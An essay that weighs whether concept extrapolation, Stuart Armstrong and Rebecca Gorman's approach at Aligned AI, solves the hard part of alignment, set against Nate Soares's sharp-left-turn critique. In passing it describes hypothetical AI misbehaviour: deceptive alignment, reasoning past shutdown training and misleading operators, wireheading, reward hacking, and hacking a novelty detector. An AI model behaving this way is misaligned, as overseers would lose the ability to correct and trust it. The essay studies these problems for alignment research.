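# Whether Concept Extrapolation Addresses the Hard Part of AI Alignment

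## What concept extrapolation is, and what people mean by the hard part of alignment

AI alignment is the attempt to build artificial intelligence systems whose goals match what people intend. Much of the difficulty comes from how people convey those intentions. Engineers rarely write a goal down exactly, so they supply examples, or numerical rewards for good behaviour, and a training process adjusts the system until its outputs fit. The examples cover only some situations. Concept extrapolation is the task of extending a concept, a feature or a goal from the situations in which a system learned it to new ones, where the examples no longer settle what it means. *Concept Extrapolation*, the introduction to a series of posts on the AI Alignment Forum, notes that the new situation may be so extreme that a system has to work out what "human being" means in a description of the world that contains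 only quantum fields.

Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman founded the Oxford company Aligned AI to work on concept extrapolation. In a public Q&A in March 2022, Armstrong repeated the company's founding claim that solving the problem for values is "necessary and almost sufficient for alignment". Other researchers think the work makes no progress on the hard part of alignment. Some of that disagreement is real, and some of it arises because people use "the hard part" to mean quite different problems.

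### When a concept comes apart

Concept extrapolation is needed because of model splintering, which happens when a system's picture of the world changes and the features used to define a goal stop making sense or stop occurring together. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview from September 2022, Armstrong took his first examples from physics. Energy means something slightly different in relativity than it did in Newton's mechanics, but the two meanings are clearly continuous. The everyday notion of temperature, as hot and cold, led both to a quantity in thermodynamics (the derivative of energy with respect to entropy) and to the study of how warmth feels to a person. An easier case is a car with a new coat of paint, which is still a car.

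Armstrong also sketched a formal version. A model of the world consists of some features, such as the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, and a probability distribution over the values those features take together. The ideal gas law describes one such distribution. A new model might instead describe the gas as atoms bouncing around. Comparing the two requires a translation from arrangements of atoms to pressure, volume and temperature. The new model purely refines the old one if this translation carries the new distribution exactly onto the old. The ideal gas law reappears as a statistical summary of the collisions if there is a single type of atom, but it may not if there are several. In that case, the change of model has exposed an error in the old one, along with anything that rested on it.

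He warned that this formalism may be too general to be very useful. It is equally easy to build toy worlds within it where extrapolation succeeds and ones where it fails because there are too many options and a wrong choice is too harmful. He thinks the difficulty of extrapolating human values is mostly a question for experiment.

### Smiling faces and the word HAPPY

The standard illustration uses an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, trained on photographs of people. Every photograph of a smiling person has the word HAPPY across it and is labeled "happy". Every photograph of an unsmiling person has the word SAD across it and is labeled "sad". The classifier is then given smiling faces with SAD across them and unsmiling faces with HAPPY.

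These are ambiguous cases, inputs on which several readings of the goal disagree even though each fits all the training examples. Each such reading is called a candidate. One candidate goes by the expression, another goes by the word, and two more, which people tend to overlook, combine the two.

| Image | Training label | Go by expression | Go by word | Require both | Accept either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
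| Smiling, HAPPY | happy | happy | happy | happy | happy |
| Unsmiling, SAD | sad | sad | sad | sad | sad |
| Smiling, SAD | none | happy | sad | sad | happy |
| Unsmiling, HAPPY | none | sad | happy | sad | happy |

A million more training pictures of the same kind would not separate these columns. If the company wanted an emotion detector, the word is a complete spurious correlation, meaning an unintended feature that matches the label in every training example. The smile is the spurious correlation if the company instead wanted a program that reads text. The photographs can't show which feature was intended, because that depends on what the company was trying to do.

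Ordinary training produces one classifier and doesn't indicate that others would have fitted the data equally well. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) says that training tends to produce the simplest goal compatible with the data, whether or not anyone intended it. Large block capitals, for example, are probably simpler to detect than a smile.

The alternative has two steps. In the generation step, a training method produces several candidates that all fit the labels but differ on new cases. This requires unlabelled data, which here means some of the conflicting photographs without correct answers. In the selection step, a person or a further rule chooses among the candidates or combines them. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) carries out the generation step by training a set of concepts that agree on the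 labelled examples and disagree on some of the unlabelled ones. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee et al.) had already split the work into learning a diverse set of hypotheses and then picking one with a little extra information, such as a few labels from the new situation.

How many images a person must label in the selection step depends on which candidates the generation step produces. Suppose the person labels a smiling face marked SAD as "happy". If the only candidates are expression and word, that label decides between them. If mixtures of the two are also candidates, it doesn't, because the rule "accept either" gives the same answer, and the person must also label an unsmiling face marked HAPPY. So whether one label is enough depends on an earlier judgement about which candidates deserve attention.

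Armstrong made a related point in the interview, using images that each show one handwritten digit above another. In training, a zero always sits above a zero and a one above a one. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a classifier could use hundreds, because even the upper-left curve of either zero is enough to predict the label. Which features are worth telling apart depends on the unlabelled images. If they include many zeros above ones, the useful split is top against bottom, but if they include digits with mismatched halves, a different split is useful. The unlabelled data therefore largely determines what the candidate features are, as well as testing them.

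Armstrong first offered the picture-sorting example as a model of a worse problem. Suppose a system earns reward for producing images that count as happy, and then gains the ability to change the writing on them. If its reward depends on the word, the easiest way to earn it is to write HAPPY across miserable faces. The ambiguous concept is now the goal itself. Applying concept extrapolation to the concepts that a system's goals or rewards depend on is called value extrapolation. An increase in the system's abilities exposed the ambiguity, which is why Armstrong thinks the toy example bears on much more powerful systems.

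### Four problems under one name

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has done the most to establish the phrase "the hard bits" in this debate. He puts the most weight on keeping a system aimed at a chosen goal as its capabilities grow. He expects a "sharp left turn", when a system's capabilities generalise widely but its alignment does not. Armstrong accepts this as the right target, so he and Soares are at least arguing about the same problem. Armstrong told AXRP that one can think of a gain in capability as a change, presumably an improvement, in a system's model of the world. He said a goal still defined in the old terms will then go "hideously wrong", and that changing the goal along with the model solves part of the alignment problem.

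Soares also stresses a different but similar-sounding problem, which is how to aim a system at any chosen concept at all. He thinks working out how to aim an advanced AI is harder than working out what to aim it at. He borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which an AI must put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to their cells, and then do nothing else. Nobody needs a theory of human values to say what a strawberry is, but it is hard to build a system that pursues this result rather than some other one and then stops.

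This difficulty doesn't appear in the photograph example because the expression candidate, once someone picks it, is itself the classifier. But when an agent learns from rewards, training shapes its policy, the part that chooses actions, and the policy may end up pursuing something other than the objective that produced its rewards. The training set-up could then contain a correct interpretation of the goal that doesn't guide the agent's behaviour.

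Researchers who work on scalable oversight have another problem in mind, which is how to judge work that humans cannot judge. Paul Christiano, who has designed several schemes for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, is probably the best known of them. A small child can tell whether a face is smiling, but hardly anyone can tell whether a very long proof is sound, or whether a plan for redesigning a chemical plant hides a fault that will show in ten years. A generation step might still produce two candidates that disagree about the plan, which would be useful to know, but the person who is supposed to choose between them could not tell which is right.

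The hard part can also mean preventing deception. Evan Hubinger and his co-authors coined the term "deceptive alignment" for a system that behaves well in training so that it can pursue a different goal later, and they treat this as a central danger. Such a system may understand exactly what people mean by "happy" and give the intended answers while they are checking, but aim at something else. Soares sees deception as a consequence of the sharp left turn. In his scenario, a developer trains an AI to accept shutdown, the training stops working once the AI's capabilities jump, and the AI then has a reason to mislead its operators.

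Whether concept extrapolation addresses the hard part depends on which of these problems a person means. If the hard part is keeping a goal intact when the world-model changes, concept extrapolation answers the problem as posed, and the dispute is over whether it can work. If it is aiming, the dispute is over whether the extrapolated concept would ever control what the system does. If it is oversight, the question is who performs the selection step, and if it is deception, the question is whether ambiguity was the problem in the first place. Two people could therefore agree about every experiment so far and still reach opposite conclusions. For Armstrong's "almost sufficient" to hold, either aiming, oversight and deception must be mostly extrapolation problems, or "almost" must allow for large gaps.

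### A short history

The idea was first published as a forum post. Armstrong and colleagues trace the term to Armstrong's *Model splintering: moving from one imperfect model to another*, which they date to 2020. Armstrong was a senior researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute before he and Gorman started their company. Companies House's *Company Overview for ALIGNED AI LIMITED (13798390)* gives the date of incorporation as 13 December 2021. EA Forum's *Aligned AI* dates the public launch to February 2022 and describes a benefit corporation that aims to reduce existential risk from AI through value extrapolation.

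Later in 2022, Aligned AI turned the smiling faces into a public benchmark for comparing methods. In an AXRP interview that September, Armstrong called the benchmark recent and said that image classification was not especially relevant to the goal. His team had chosen image classification because the theory seemed developed enough to need some practical experience, and they planned to move on to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act by receiving rewards.

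CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent runs past monsters and lava to reach a coin. During training the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go to the right" earn the same reward. When the coin is placed elsewhere, an ordinary agent still runs and jumps capably but often goes straight past it. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations even though its training reward was correct. In the CoinRun paper of September 2023, Armstrong and colleagues used ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), a then proprietary algorithm, to generate both interpretations of the reward as candidate reward functions, and let a person choose between them by looking at one picture for each.

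On 9 September 2025 Daniels and colleagues, with Armstrong and Gorman again among the authors, posted a paper that describes a method with the same name and tests it on several image datasets with complete spurious correlations. It also reports what they call an early application to language models, on a benchmark for detecting tampering with the measurements people use to judge an outcome.

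## The case that concept extrapolation is the centre of alignment

Armstrong and Gorman's case starts from the fact that people find it much easier to give examples of what they want from an AI than to define it. *Concept extrapolation key posts*, Armstrong's guide to the series, describes model splintering as a problem for almost every alignment method. The argument is spread over several posts and interviews, and put together it runs roughly like this:

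1. People can point to examples of low-impact, safe or helpful behaviour, but every definition that fits the examples breaks down somewhere among the situations a powerful system could bring about.
2. Every alignment proposal relies on some concept of this kind, so every proposal needs a way to extend its concepts. Concept extrapolation is therefore necessary.
3. A powerful system cannot avoid situations that current human values leave undefined, so it has to extend those values as well.
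4. A system that extends them well, starting from some basic information about what people value, has little left to get wrong. Concept extrapolation is therefore almost sufficient.
5. A gain in capability is a change in the system's model of the world, so the goals should change along with the model.

### Why a safe AI would need human values

Armstrong argued against the view that alignment divides into two jobs, first getting a powerful AI to do anything at all safely and then giving it human values. Yudkowsky's strawberry task fits that view.

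Armstrong replied that a superintelligence couldn't even copy two strawberries safely without knowing what people care about. Anything it does affects the world, and physics doesn't determine which effects count as large or dangerous. Suppose the AI works out that it has slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that this will shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Killing everyone would displace far less mass than that shift, but people would object to an AI that did so to correct the orbits. If the AI uses swarms of nanobots to copy the strawberries, it also has to decide who, if anyone, may use the nanobots afterwards.

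Armstrong added that people are indifferent to some large effects, such as chaotic changes in the weather. A commenter objected that people leave the weather to luck only because they can't control it. An AI that foresaw that running a fan would steer a hurricane into a city would have a harder task than a person who turns on the fan without foreseeing this. Armstrong answered that people would still be mostly indifferent if the same weather arrived six days late. The objection seems to support his case, since it adds to the effects a capable system must evaluate.

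In *Value generalisation theory of change* (2026), Armstrong now uses the term "value generalisation" and extends the argument to most standard alignment failures. These include Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops tracking what people want once someone optimises it, and wireheading, in which a system seizes control of its own reward signal. He counts both as failures to extend a concept to a new situation. He also expects an optimising system to seek out situations where its concepts fail, because a high score is often easiest to get there.

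He had spent years trying to solve alignment in separate pieces. One approach makes an AI indifferent to whether people switch it off. Such an AI won't resist being switched off, but it won't protect the off switch either, and might melt it down to make a commemorative coin. It could also create sub-agents that nobody can interrupt. People wanted an AI that respects the purpose of an off switch, which requires the AI to extend that purpose to each new case.

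Relying on a well-informed person's uncoerced feedback runs into similar trouble. A list of the future positions of every atom would be accurate, but the person would learn nothing from it. Holding a gun to someone's head is coercion, but a parent would want to hear "do this or your child dies" if it were true and there was no time to explain, as long as the AI hadn't arranged the danger. These cases make it plausible that formal definitions can't cover every case. Armstrong's further claim, that nobody can solve one part of alignment apart from the rest, has weaker support because it rests mainly on the limits of the methods he tried.

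### Situations that human values leave undefined

In *Beyond the human training distribution*, Armstrong imagines a company that trains an AI chief executive on good and bad business decisions and the share-price changes that followed. The AI switches the company to making semi-sentient teddy bears, grown partly from cloned human brain tissue, which serve as personal assistants. It hands out prototypes at the shareholders' meeting. The public reacts badly, the government bans further production, and the company shuts down. The shareholders now own the only such bears, which bring them status and are excellent listeners. The AI planned all of this, without hacking the stock ticker or doing anything else obviously degenerate.

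The plan delivers value to shareholders while the share price goes to zero. This is unexpected but not morally puzzling, because one can try to compare the worth of the bears with that of the lost shares. But most people have never thought about whether anyone should make such bears, and Armstrong felt he could come down on either side. He calls such situations morally underdefined, meaning that the facts may be clear but human values don't yet settle how to judge them. His favourite historical example is the start of the American Civil War. The constitution seemed to rule out secession, but nobody had decided whether a president could prevent it. Lincoln claimed war powers to do so, while his predecessor had held that secession was illegal but that the federal government couldn't stop it.

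The stakes can be much higher. If engineers could make imperfect software copies of human brains, they might end death and most suffering, but subtly change people's personalities or gradually erase their memories. An AI that made the wrong decision about whether to do this could do enormous damage.

Armstrong argues that even a cautious AI couldn't steer clear of such cases, because a superintelligence foresees too much. Even the dullest company it could set up might hire someone who later spends the salary on making the bears. The AI could avoid hiring that person, but it would have to give something up, and it can't decide whether that is worthwhile without some view about the bears.

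People do extend their values to new cases. Their conclusions depend on which analogy they think of first, but they rarely decide that hacking the stock ticker is the moral thing to do. Armstrong told AXRP that one can trace a fairly straight line from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. He acknowledged that such extensions sometimes fail, and he thinks humans are more likely than AIs to extend their values into something actively evil. The successes took generations of argument, so they are limited evidence about a system that must decide quickly.

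In forum answers, Armstrong described the aim as having an AI construct reasonable extensions of human values, whereas others had hoped to find the true, idealised ones. He doesn't claim that every underdefined question has one right answer. This makes it easier to defend the claim that concept extrapolation is nearly sufficient for alignment, because any acceptable extension would do. The better a system is at extending concepts, the less precise its instructions need to be. Frodo, for example, could understand an order to throw the ring into Mount Doom without a clause forbidding him to rename his house "Mount Doom" and use the fireplace. Armstrong thinks an AI with the same ability could start from a short list of principles.

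The premise about capability is meant to show when this ability should operate. Armstrong contrasts the ability with many approaches to corrigibility, the property of letting people correct a system. He told AXRP that these approaches remove one goal and install another, and then have to deal with the bad incentives this creates. An extrapolating AI would have a single process for extending its values, and in hindsight its changes would look like those of an agent that had been learning its goal all along.

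But as Armstrong notes in *Value generalisation 2* (2026), an AI can test its model of the world against reality, while it has no comparable test for values. Biologists could drop the idea of a vital force once it stopped being useful, but an AI instructed to prevent suffering can't drop suffering and has to find something in the new model to stand for it. A change of model therefore supplies new features and a reason to revisit the goal, but it doesn't determine which new feature should take the old one's place.

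### Videos of happy people

Suppose people train an AI on videos of happy people, with lower rewards for videos of sad ones. The usual fear is that it will fill the universe with videos of happy people. Armstrong told AXRP that the hypothesis that the rewards are for the videos themselves always fits the data best, since the rewards did depend on the videos. But a system with a good model of the world can easily form another hypothesis, that the videos show what real people look like when they are happy. Its model probably already contains the relevant clusters of behaviour and hormones. Fitting the videos to human happiness is much easier than fitting them to stock prices or the movements of Jupiter's moons.

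The intended reading might therefore rank only a little below the literal one. If designers could rule out wireheading, the next strongest candidate would be close to what people wanted. Armstrong gave 40% odds that some formula defines wireheading clearly enough to set it aside. He said he strongly believed the wider argument, but acknowledged, "I have not proven this result."

The comparison with Jupiter's moons is a weak test because harmful readings pass it too. "Put real people in front of cameras and make them smile" and "keep everyone in a drugged state of contentment" both fit the videos far better than anything about moons. The argument works only if the intended reading is near the top of the list, and Armstrong does not estimate how many harmful readings rank above it.

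If the right reading is among the candidates, Armstrong thinks most of the problem is solved. The designers can tell the AI which one they meant, or, if there are two, the AI can pursue both, as he suggested in his forum answers. One way to combine candidates, which he mentioned to AXRP, is to take the logarithm of each one's value and add the results. If each value grows in proportion to the resources spent on it, the total is highest when the AI divides its resources equally. Making people happy would then get half the resources if it were one of two candidates, a hundredth if it were one of a hundred, and none if it were missing. Choosing the right candidate can multiply its share, but only if that candidate has been generated. This is why his team worked on the generation step first, and why he regards asking a person to choose as a stopgap.

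This doesn't work when candidates directly oppose each other. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, gave the example of wanting a high bank balance. One candidate is that he always wants it high, and another is that he wants it high until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length, and low after that. Both fit everything he has done so far, but past that length there is no compromise between them. Armstrong replied that an AI should ignore unexplained reversals in values, just as scientists ignore the hypothesis that a law of nature will flip for no reason. He would rule them out partly by their complexity and partly by people's preferences about how their own preferences should behave. That seems reasonable, but it means much of the choosing happens before anyone sees the list of candidates.

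### Whether "necessary" is true by definition

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, thought Armstrong's argument established very little. He wrote that a superintelligent AI will of course contain information about human values, since even GPT-3 contained a great deal. But this doesn't mean that designers must build in all of human values, including people's views on exotic philosophical cases.

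If "value" covers any concept that people want an AI to apply correctly, including "help", "ask" and "off", then concept extrapolation is necessary for alignment almost by definition, because any AI that behaves acceptably in a new situation has extended some such concept. *Value generalisation theory of change* comes close to this position. In it, Armstrong considers whether partial value generalisation, combined with some other method, could align an AI. He says the combination would itself solve full generalisation, because solving alignment means solving value generalisation. On this reading, the success of another method could never be evidence against his claim.

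The claim is more informative if it means that designers must give the AI an explicit mechanism for extending values. *Value generalisation 2* considers whether the AI could instead learn to generalise through people's corrections, or through more intelligence and more data. Armstrong finds neither reliable. He says that corrections haven't worked so far, and that the AI might learn to deceive people before it learns to generalise.

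To illustrate what current models lack, Armstrong gave Claude 5 Fable a disguised version of an old story in which Plato defines man as a featherless biped and Diogenes holds up a plucked chicken. In Armstrong's version, a scientist defines humans by their upright stature and lack of natural clothing, and a listener grabs a small, pale, rather stupid "fellow" by the neck. The model recognised the resemblance but didn't ask whether the fellow might be a chicken. Armstrong admits that the prompt was misleading, which was his point, but one prompt is weak evidence about what training can't achieve. He also says his programme doesn't depend on that prediction.

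Others think an AI can be safe without extending values as humans do. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that an AI's motivations need only produce safe behaviour on the dangerous inputs it actually meets. Image classifiers make mistakes that no human would, yet some are reliable enough to use outside their training data. The essay still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motivations in smarter-than-human AIs. *Broadening the training set for alignment* suggests widening the training data so that fewer situations fall outside it. A network trained on forks with three to five tines may well misjudge one with six, and training it on more kinds of fork would leave fewer unfamiliar cases. The post admits that it is unclear how much this would help with alignment.

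### The exchange over alternatives

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, agreed with Armstrong that nobody should want a powerful AI with no connection to human values, but disagreed about how much it must know about them. He asked readers to imagine working as Alice's assistant. Alice might ask for as much help as possible, provided the assistant avoids anything she would consider catastrophic and does nothing when in doubt, which seems doable. If she instead asked the assistant to turn her preferences into a mathematical function and maximise it in every situation, however bizarre, the job would be much harder and mistakes more dangerous.

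Armstrong suspected that even the cautious assistant would need to know so much about Alice's preferences that little would remain to be learned. Byrnes disagreed, arguing that an AI could watch many YouTube videos and form a concept of behaviour that people widely regard as uncontroversial. More complicated norms would take more videos, but attaching the AI's motivation to the concept would be no harder.

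So Armstrong asked what such an AI should do if its actions will determine which of two new AI designs people deploy, when both lead to unfamiliar situations. Shah said it should explain the options and their consequences to a person and ask. If the answer depends on the order of the questions, it should ask the person how to present them. If that fails too, it can average the options or pick at random. Byrnes would have the AI act only on plans that bear almost no resemblance to "I'm causing destruction" or "the supervisor wouldn't like this". He suggested that it send people raw data to inspect, to keep it from steering their answers by how it phrases questions. Another commenter warned that an AI searching for plans that pass handwritten tests will find ones that break rules nobody wrote down.

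Armstrong's longer reply raised a similar worry, that an AI might persuade someone with a video that looks ordinary but has a colour scheme that hypnotises that particular viewer. Byrnes said this assumed an AI trying to earn good marks from human judges, which wasn't the design he had in mind.

Armstrong argued that even an AI that defers to humans must know what matters in order to know when to ask. For example, "Shall I move six centimetres to the right?" is a pointless question unless a cat is between the AI and the wall. A commenter answered that a well-meaning person could help an alien without knowing its extrapolated preferences, making some mistakes but probably no catastrophic ones. Armstrong doubted this, because the helper would need to understand how the alien's mind works. The commenter replied that the helper would learn that first and be very careful until then.

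By this stage the two sides were closer than the slogan suggests. Armstrong agreed that an AI doesn't need to know all of human values if it has enough basic assumptions to work them out when needed. Shah thinks deference to people could be one of those assumptions, while Armstrong thinks deference works best in an AI that is already well aligned. The critics seem right that Armstrong hasn't shown designers must solve value extrapolation in full. His stronger point is that a deferential AI must still extend concepts such as "consent" and "manipulation" to new situations, and that mistakes in doing so could be as serious as any others.

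### What "almost" leaves out

The largest omission is the step from knowing values to acting on them. Armstrong himself says in *Value generalisation 2* that deducing the right values does no good if the AI follows completely different ones. He proposes building the extrapolation mechanism into the AI's goals from the start, and points to existing research on directing AI agents towards uncertain goals. The claim that concept extrapolation is nearly sufficient for alignment depends heavily on this step, which Soares regards as the harder problem. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* likewise denies that the main obstacle is an AI's confusion about what its supervisors want.

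*Learning Theory*, a research agenda from Britain's AI Security Institute, lists several reasons why a model that did well in training might act unsafely elsewhere, including unfamiliar inputs, hostile prompts, badly specified rewards and failures of human oversight. Armstrong could plausibly treat all of these as extrapolation problems. The agenda also lists a hidden optimiser, a process inside the system that pursues its own goal. Finding better candidates for the intended goal wouldn't obviously remove that process.

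Some problems would remain even for an AI that knew and shared its user's values. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, gave the example of someone who threatens to create vast simulated suffering unless the user hands over most of their resources. Shah considered this a separate kind of problem, because the user already knows the outcome is bad and only lacks a good way to respond to threats. Dai answered that people who are unsure of their values are easier to threaten, since someone who knew that other goods could outweigh suffering would have less reason to give in. Shah accepted the point. So extending values well would make some threats less effective, but the user would still need a strategy for dealing with them.

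### Whether imperfect methods help

Armstrong later made a more modest claim, which doesn't require concept extrapolation to be necessary or sufficient. He says alignment is usually seen as a dam holding back rising AI capability. On this view, a method that works at one level of capability fails at a higher one, and combining two flawed methods gains little. An AI clever enough to escape from a box, for example, can usually also exploit an incomplete definition of human flourishing.

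He thinks extrapolation methods behave differently, because they are meant to carry an alignment method safely from one situation to the next. A method that works for one transition may work for others, and two incomplete methods may succeed together where each fails alone. Suppose one moral principle is that a good thing for two beings is worth twice as much as for one, and another is that a human's happiness is worth ten times a dog's. Neither principle alone is enough to compare two happy humans with one dog nineteen times as happy as each of them. Together they favour the humans, by twenty to nineteen.

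The two principles in this example are incomplete, though neither is wrong. Nothing in the example is trying to exploit what they leave out, but a powerful optimiser could do so unless it recognised that its principles didn't settle the case. Armstrong considers this recognition valuable by itself, since an AI that notices it is in an unfamiliar situation can stop or call in a person. However, he warns that a separate detector for unfamiliar situations would become a target for the AI to hack, so designers would have to build this ability into how the AI learns.

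## The case that it misses the hard part

Armstrong's proposal depends on an AI's goal changing along with its model of the world. Soares expects the two to stop changing together just when it matters most, and he doubts that work on ambiguous photographs does much to prevent this.

### Why capabilities might outrun alignment

In his 2022 essay on the sharp left turn, Soares predicts that some team will eventually build an AI that masters fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, going far beyond anything in its training. It wouldn't need practice at its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the Moon without natural selection ever favoring good rocket engineers. It also wouldn't have to redesign itself, since humans are far more capable than chimpanzees without being able to rewrite their own brains.

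He thinks training can produce this kind of general ability by accident, because a system can learn the same lessons about accurate thinking from many different tasks. He compares those lessons to the laws of arithmetic, which explain many facts about what happens when people pool their apples and divide them up. A system that has learned some of these lessons tends to move towards the rest, and Soares calls this an attractor well. Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, quotes Yudkowsky making a similar point about beliefs, which is that a system with a wrong belief makes wrong predictions, and training then corrects the belief.

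But the well has a free parameter, Soares's term for whatever the system is trying to achieve. Accurate thinking serves almost any goal, so better thinking doesn't move the system's goal towards the one its developers intended. If a goal matches the intended one on every test case, training has no error to correct, however badly the two diverge elsewhere. Armstrong could agree with all of this, since the classifier that reads the word instead of the smile is an example of it.

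Soares also expects that as AI systems become more capable, they will lose good behaviour that training had produced. In a weak system, accepting shutdown is little more than a habit. A stronger system can work out that shutdown would hinder its goals, whatever they are. Soares expects this reasoning to override the habit, much as a better grasp of arithmetic corrects old mistakes in addition.

Soares supports this mainly with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection shaped humans only to spread their genes, but it did so by giving them hunger and sexual desire. Their ancestors couldn't have reasoned about genes. When humans became able to, they didn't adopt spreading their genes as a goal, and they invented condoms. Clever people often want more accurate beliefs, but hardly any want to replace the enjoyment of food with a calculation about descendants. This is one case, and Soares acknowledges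 that human designers, unlike natural selection, can foresee the problem and adjust how they train AI.

### Gains that training does not supply

An obvious answer is to keep training the system. In a companion essay that reviews other people's research plans, Soares has an imagined version of the researcher Vivek Hebbar give this answer. Every training step makes the system slightly more capable and gives it slightly more information about the goal. With a perfect measure of good outcomes, developers could train until the system was both capable and aligned.

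Soares replies that this assumes all of the system's abilities come from training. Much of what modern humans can do is stored in culture and textbooks, and very little of it is in their genes. An AI might similarly gain many of its abilities by building on its own discoveries, and those gains wouldn't correct its goal.

He makes a related objection to training a second system to report what the first one has learned. He imagines scientists scanning the brains of mammals throughout their evolution. By the time primates appear, the scientists can decode the visual cortex quite well. Then the animals invent language and abstract mathematics, and the scientists can't decode these new thoughts with their existing tools. The second system might fail in the same way when developers most need it.

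The argument also applies to concept extrapolation. In the experiments so far, researchers run the generation step themselves, using unlabelled examples they have collected. If a system's world-model changes while it is in use, the system itself has to notice that a concept no longer has one clear meaning, generate candidate interpretations and choose among them. It also has to be motivated to do so.

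### An AI that makes diamond

Soares isolates the difficulty with a simpler example than Yudkowsky's strawberries. Suppose someone wants an AI to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. This AI never has to stop or accept correction, and diamond is easy to define as carbon atoms bonded covalently in a tetrahedral lattice. Soares thinks researchers have basically no idea how to build such an AI. They could train one to make diamond-like things in many environments, but he expects it to pursue something else after the sharp left turn. He would consider a reliable diamond maximiser an enormous advance, because it would show that people can keep a highly capable system directed at a goal they chose.

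He uses the example against a proposal to make AIs truthful. Truth is much harder to pin down than diamond, because it depends on what the operators believe, what an AI can honestly leave out, and which ways of translating its concepts into human ones count as manipulation. If nobody can direct an AI at diamond, then directing one at truth is also out of reach. Similarly, someone who had worked out exactly what "happy" should mean in every situation would still not know how to direct an AI at happiness, just as knowing the structure of diamond doesn't tell anyone how to direct an AI at diamond.

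The diamond example doesn't completely separate aiming from extrapolation. An AI learns about diamonds through cameras and other sensors, so "make diamond" and "make things that register as diamond" could both fit its training. Some of a diamond-maker's failures could therefore come from extending the concept wrongly, and a generation step might help by producing both candidates. But choosing the right candidate wouldn't by itself make the AI keep acting on it.

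### The 2022 exchange

Soares wrote most of his review as dialogues with imagined versions of other researchers, but he quotes Armstrong and Gorman directly. He hadn't been able to understand Armstrong's views from what Armstrong had published, and when he showed the two of them a draft, they asked to be quoted.

The exchange opens with Armstrong's plan for Aligned AI to sell value extrapolation as a service for limited AI systems, since companies want algorithms that don't misbehave in new situations. The company would then gradually upgrade the service into a full alignment method before anyone built artificial general intelligence. Rob Bensinger, who helped Soares edit the review, had replied to this plan on Twitter that he doubted work on narrow systems would carry over to general ones. He agreed that researchers must eventually solve value extrapolation, but thought the big bottleneck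 was interpretability, the effort to understand what goes on inside an AI.

Soares liked this reply but was less dismissive of concept extrapolation. He thought some version of it might help with the core problem if it succeeded far beyond his expectations, which was high praise by his standards. He asked how it dealt with the sharp left turn, and which current research on image classifiers would help.

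Gorman accepted that capabilities form an attractor well and that a strong understanding of human values doesn't come as easily. She saw this as a reason to invest in giving AIs that understanding. Nobody knows when or where superintelligence will arise, so she wanted a scaled-down problem that people could start on immediately, and she hoped some of the methods would generalise.

Soares still couldn't find a plan beyond making better training data. His example was a medical classifier that should recognise an untreated collapsed lung. Chest drains, which doctors insert as treatment, are easier to detect than the collapse itself, so developers need data that separates the two.

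In an email that Soares reproduces, Armstrong then described an AI that learns a simple proxy for the goal in a simple environment. The proxy fails once the AI has a more complicated model of the world. His company wanted the change of model to trigger an update of the reward function, so that any gain in capability would immediately bring "alignment increases (or at least alignment changes)". He presented the smiling-face benchmark as a much simplified example. In it, the labelled photographs represent the simple environment, the unlabelled ones represent the more complicated model, and producing several candidate reward functions is the first step towards better alignment.

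As Soares understood it, Armstrong wanted alignment to generalise when capabilities do, and hoped to get image classifiers to ask for labels on ambiguous data. Soares thought it would be embarrassing not to try the second idea, but he put it on a list of "shallow alignment ideas". If developers could already make a highly capable AI pursue a concept of their choosing, he thought asking for clarification would be "a nice extra saving throw" (in role-playing games, a last chance to escape harm). He didn't think it helped them get the AI to pursue the concept.

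This summary gives too much weight to the request for labels. Armstrong replied that asking a person was a minor part of the method. But a better rule for choosing among candidates wouldn't answer the objection, because the chosen candidate would still have to govern what the AI does.

Soares ended with a rough tally of the approaches he had discussed:

| Soares's judgement | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
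| Attacks a part of the core difficulty | About 3 | Research supported by his own institute |
| Could help with the core difficulty if it succeeds wildly | 1 or 2 | The search for "natural abstractions", concepts that any mind would find useful; very ambitious interpretability |
| Mostly doesn't help with the core difficulty, but might add a small safety boost | About 2 | Concept extrapolation; current interpretability work |
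| Assumes the difficulty away or tries to avoid it | 9 or more | Truthful AI; dividing AI into separate services |

Concept extrapolation therefore did better than most of the list, and Soares allowed that a more ambitious version might do more. Armstrong's later CoinRun work came closer to what Soares had asked for, because it dealt with the rewards that train an agent. But an agent playing a simple video game doesn't undergo anything like a sharp left turn.

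The tally also put today's interpretability research in the same row as concept extrapolation, although Bensinger saw interpretability as the bottleneck. Gorman had said that her company was also working towards interpretability. Armstrong explained that when the algorithm queries a person about a smiling face with SAD written on it, the person can see which readings it is comparing. This is useful, but it shows the readings that training has left open, and a person would still need to know which one a finished system was pursuing. Soares doubts that even much better interpretability would be enough. The tools would have to keep working on difficult concepts after the sharp left turn, and the AI would need an architecture that people could aim. People would also have to understand it deeply enough to aim it.

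### Where the two sides part

Armstrong and Soares disagree about whether anyone can tie a goal to a changing world-model, and whether the goal would stay tied to it if the AI rapidly became more capable.

They are closer on the first point than the exchange suggests. Soares praised the work on natural abstractions because it tries to identify an AI's concepts in a way that stays stable when the AI changes how it divides up the world. He called this the first step towards directing an AI's motivations at a particular concept. Concept extrapolation has nearly the same aim, but Soares objected that he couldn't see how teaching classifiers to handle ambiguous images would achieve it.

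The second, deeper disagreement is about whether the AI would use the extrapolation mechanism at all. Suppose an AI runs a chemical plant and has to keep emissions safe, and its training defined "safe" by a list of known pollutants. It then discovers a new class of compounds that isn't on the list. A working mechanism would produce several ways of extending "safe" to these compounds and choose among them, perhaps by asking a person. This is what Armstrong means by a capability gain that updates the goal. But if the AI's main goal is output, and it has become much more capable, it has a reason to skip the mechanism.

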